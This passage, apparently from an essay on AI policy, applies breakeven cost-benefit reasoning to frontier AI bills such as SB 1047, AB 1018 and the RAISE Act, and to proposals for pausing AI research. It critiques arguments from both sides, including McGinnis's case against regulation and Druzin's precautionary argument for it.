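Lifland and colleagues admit that risk assessment is subjective, which leaves the system vulnerable to government malice or incompetence. Whether an assessor reports 0.9 percent or 1.1 percent can decide whether a company may continue, and no experiment could distinguish between the two estimates. They would therefore start with simpler rules, such as minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research.

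### Counting only the costs

With so many inputs missing, advocates can choose values that suit them. Opponents of a bill often publish its cost without a figure to compare it with. Rinehart (2025), in *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill*, used four language models to estimate that AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions, would cost a company $2 million to $6 million over a decade. He also objected that bills of this kind assume human oversight improves outcomes "regardless of cost or context". AB 1018 isn't a frontier AI bill, but people make the same argument about frontier AI bills.

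A reader who sees only a cost may well treat the benefits as zero. A breakeven calculation shows how large the benefits would have to be to match the cost. A cost of $6 million over ten years is $600,000 a year. If a company makes 100,000 decisions a year about loans or jobs, and a wrong refusal costs the applicant $6,000, the bill breaks even if it corrects 1 decision in 1,000. At a company that makes only 1,000 decisions a year, it must correct 1 in 10. Rinehart's figures are therefore a good argument for exempting small users, but not for rejecting the whole bill.

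Rinehart has a reasonable defense. Someone has to estimate a bill's costs, and its sponsors rarely do. The sponsors are better placed to explain what the bill will achieve, so it is fair to publish the cost and leave them to justify it. Rinehart's quoted objection is about effectiveness, which is the right question to ask. Judging a bill by its total cost alone is a mistake, though, and his earlier post on AI legislation avoided it.

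### Pricing a harsher bill

Analysts can also make a bill fail by analyzing a stricter version of it. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a case against the vetoed California bill by the trade group Chamber of Progress, says that any developer of a covered model must affirm that the model "will not come close to possessing a hazardous capability". The group complains that developers would have to certify safety before they had begun testing.

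That wording comes from an early draft, where the statement was an optional way to avoid most of the bill's other duties. A developer who couldn't make it could still train the model under a safety protocol. The final bill dropped the statement. The blogger thezvi explains in *Guide to SB 1047* that under the final version "No one ever has to 'prove' anything". Developers had to write and follow a reasonable safety plan to keep their models from posing an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

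The breakeven point could depend heavily on whether the bill requires an impossible certification or a safety plan. If a company had to abandon a model worth $2 billion a year because it couldn't provide the certification, the bill would need to lower the yearly risk of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.2 percentage points to break even. If the company instead needed a safety plan that cost $20 million, a reduction of 0.002 percentage points would be enough.

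In fairness to the trade group, bills change quickly, and an organization can only attack the text that exists when it writes. In August 2024 legislators also removed a proposed state regulator (Fortune, 2024). Anthropic then told Governor Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed the harm to the industry, though it still worried about overly broad enforcement. A better defense of the trade group is that words such as "unreasonable" could be read harshly, and a company should account for that risk. If there is a 10 percent chance that a court or an official would block the $2 billion model, the expected cost rises by $200 million. An opponent can include this sum without treating the harsh reading as certain.

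In its letter, Anthropic weighed benefits against costs, but the benefits it gave were greater transparency and more investment in risk reduction. These are reasons to expect a reduction in risk but are not themselves a reduction. The letter would have been more useful if it had included an estimate of how large a reduction would justify the costs.

### Setting the whole loss against the cost

Supporters tend to make the opposite mistake and compare a law's cost with everything that AI might destroy. In a commentary on an earlier draft of SB 1047, LawAI wrote that its safeguards "would substantially mitigate the risks posed by frontier AI systems". It acknowledged that the bill might inhibit open-source development, but argued that the risks of releasing dangerous models justified the precaution. It should have weighed that cost against only the part of those risks that the bill would remove.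 The argument depends most on the size of that reduction, which LawAI called substantial without giving a number or evidence.

A letter from the New York State Assembly (2026) calls coordinated efforts to slow AI development "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe". A mechanism that could prevent a disaster may still have a small chance of doing so. And if only slowing development can prevent the catastrophe, nobody can credit New York's own disclosure law, the RAISE Act, with preventing it.

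The same mistake appears in economic research. *The Economics of p(doom)* compares the 10 percent of consumption that society should pay to avoid AI catastrophe with actual spending, which one source put at about $50 million in 2020. It calls the underinvestment "colossal". But the 10 percent figure doesn't show how much risk another dollar of research would remove. Parson made the same objection to Posner's method.

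The gap is so large that the conclusion may be right anyway. World consumption is very roughly $80 trillion a year, so 10 percent is $8 trillion. Spending another $50 million a year would be worthwhile if it removed 1 part in 160,000 of the risk. This is a strong argument for some additional research, but it doesn't help in choosing between research projects or between laws, because almost any of them would pass such an easy test.

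This way of arguing is most defensible when a rule is cheap. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends requiring developers to register large models with the government, and calls the downside "practically negligible" beside the many risks from AI. The downside should instead be compared with how much registration would reduce those risks, and registration alone prevents nothing. But if it costs $1 million a year, it has to lower the annual risk of a $1 trillion loss by only 1 in a million to break even, and officials who know which models exist can probably respond better to an emergency. *Pitfalls* also sensibly says that rules which stop companies from deploying certain models would need careful cost-benefit analysis.

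### Leaving out what AI would have provided

A supporter of a frontier AI law can estimate the reduction in risk correctly and still leave out the benefits that slower progress would delay. In 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed that the United States and China agree to a temporary pause in frontier research. Asked about the lost growth, its head, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Semafor that anyone who wants to benefit from the growth will "need to avoid the risks involved".

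It is true that people who die in a catastrophe don't enjoy any later growth, so an analyst shouldn't count the benefits of AI as if they were certain. But the pause also postpones benefits in the cases where no catastrophe would have happened. Suppose that new medicines developed with AI would save 10,000 American lives a year, and a pause delays them all by a year. At $13 million per life, that delay costs $130 billion. If the catastrophe would cause a $1 trillion loss, the pause would have to lower its probability by 13 percentage points to break even on the medicines alone. If it would kill everyone in the country, the pause would have to lower its probability by about 1 in 34,000.

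Kokotajlo's reply therefore works if the danger is extinction and the pause clearly reduces it. For smaller disasters, the lost medicines could easily outweigh the benefit of a pause. Amodei does count such losses, citing AI's great benefits as one reason to oppose a pause, along with the danger that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. He too gives no figures, and his company earns its money from the technology, so his judgment deserves the same scrutiny as anyone else's.

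### McGinnis and the duty to regulate

The law professor John McGinnis thinks there is an "overwhelming case against" regulating AI for existential risk. He regards the danger as speculative and the losses from restraint as large, both in forgone benefits and in ground lost to rival countries. Druzin and colleagues reply with the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for ignoring a danger that may be irreversible. They draw on Sunstein's work and argue that international law and the right to life oblige states to act. In their view, a nonzero risk of immense harm is enough to require action, and they don't claim that a catastrophe is likely.

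A breakeven calculation weakens both arguments. Suppose that regulation costs $100 billion a year in lost benefits. If the alternative is the death of every American, valued at $4.4 quadrillion, regulation breaks even if it lowers the yearly risk by 1 in 44,000. McGinnis would have to be confident that the true reduction is smaller than that to call the case against regulation overwhelming on grounds of cost, and nobody can be that confident about a speculative danger. His point about rivals is better. If American rules merely moved the most dangerous work to a less careful country, they might not lower the risk at all, and then they would not break even however large the assumed loss.

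Druzin and colleagues' argument has the reverse problem. A risk above zero gives a state a reason to look for something that reduces it, but doesn't show that a particular law would. Requiring reports, imposing a 90-day wait and banning frontier research could all count as precautions, and the precautionary principle gives no way to choose among them. Breakeven analysis doesn't help much either if the loss is extinction, since all three would probably pass. If the loss is a $1 trillion disaster, the $100 billion regulation would have to lower the yearly risk by 10 percentage points to break even, and its supporters would have to explain how it would do that.
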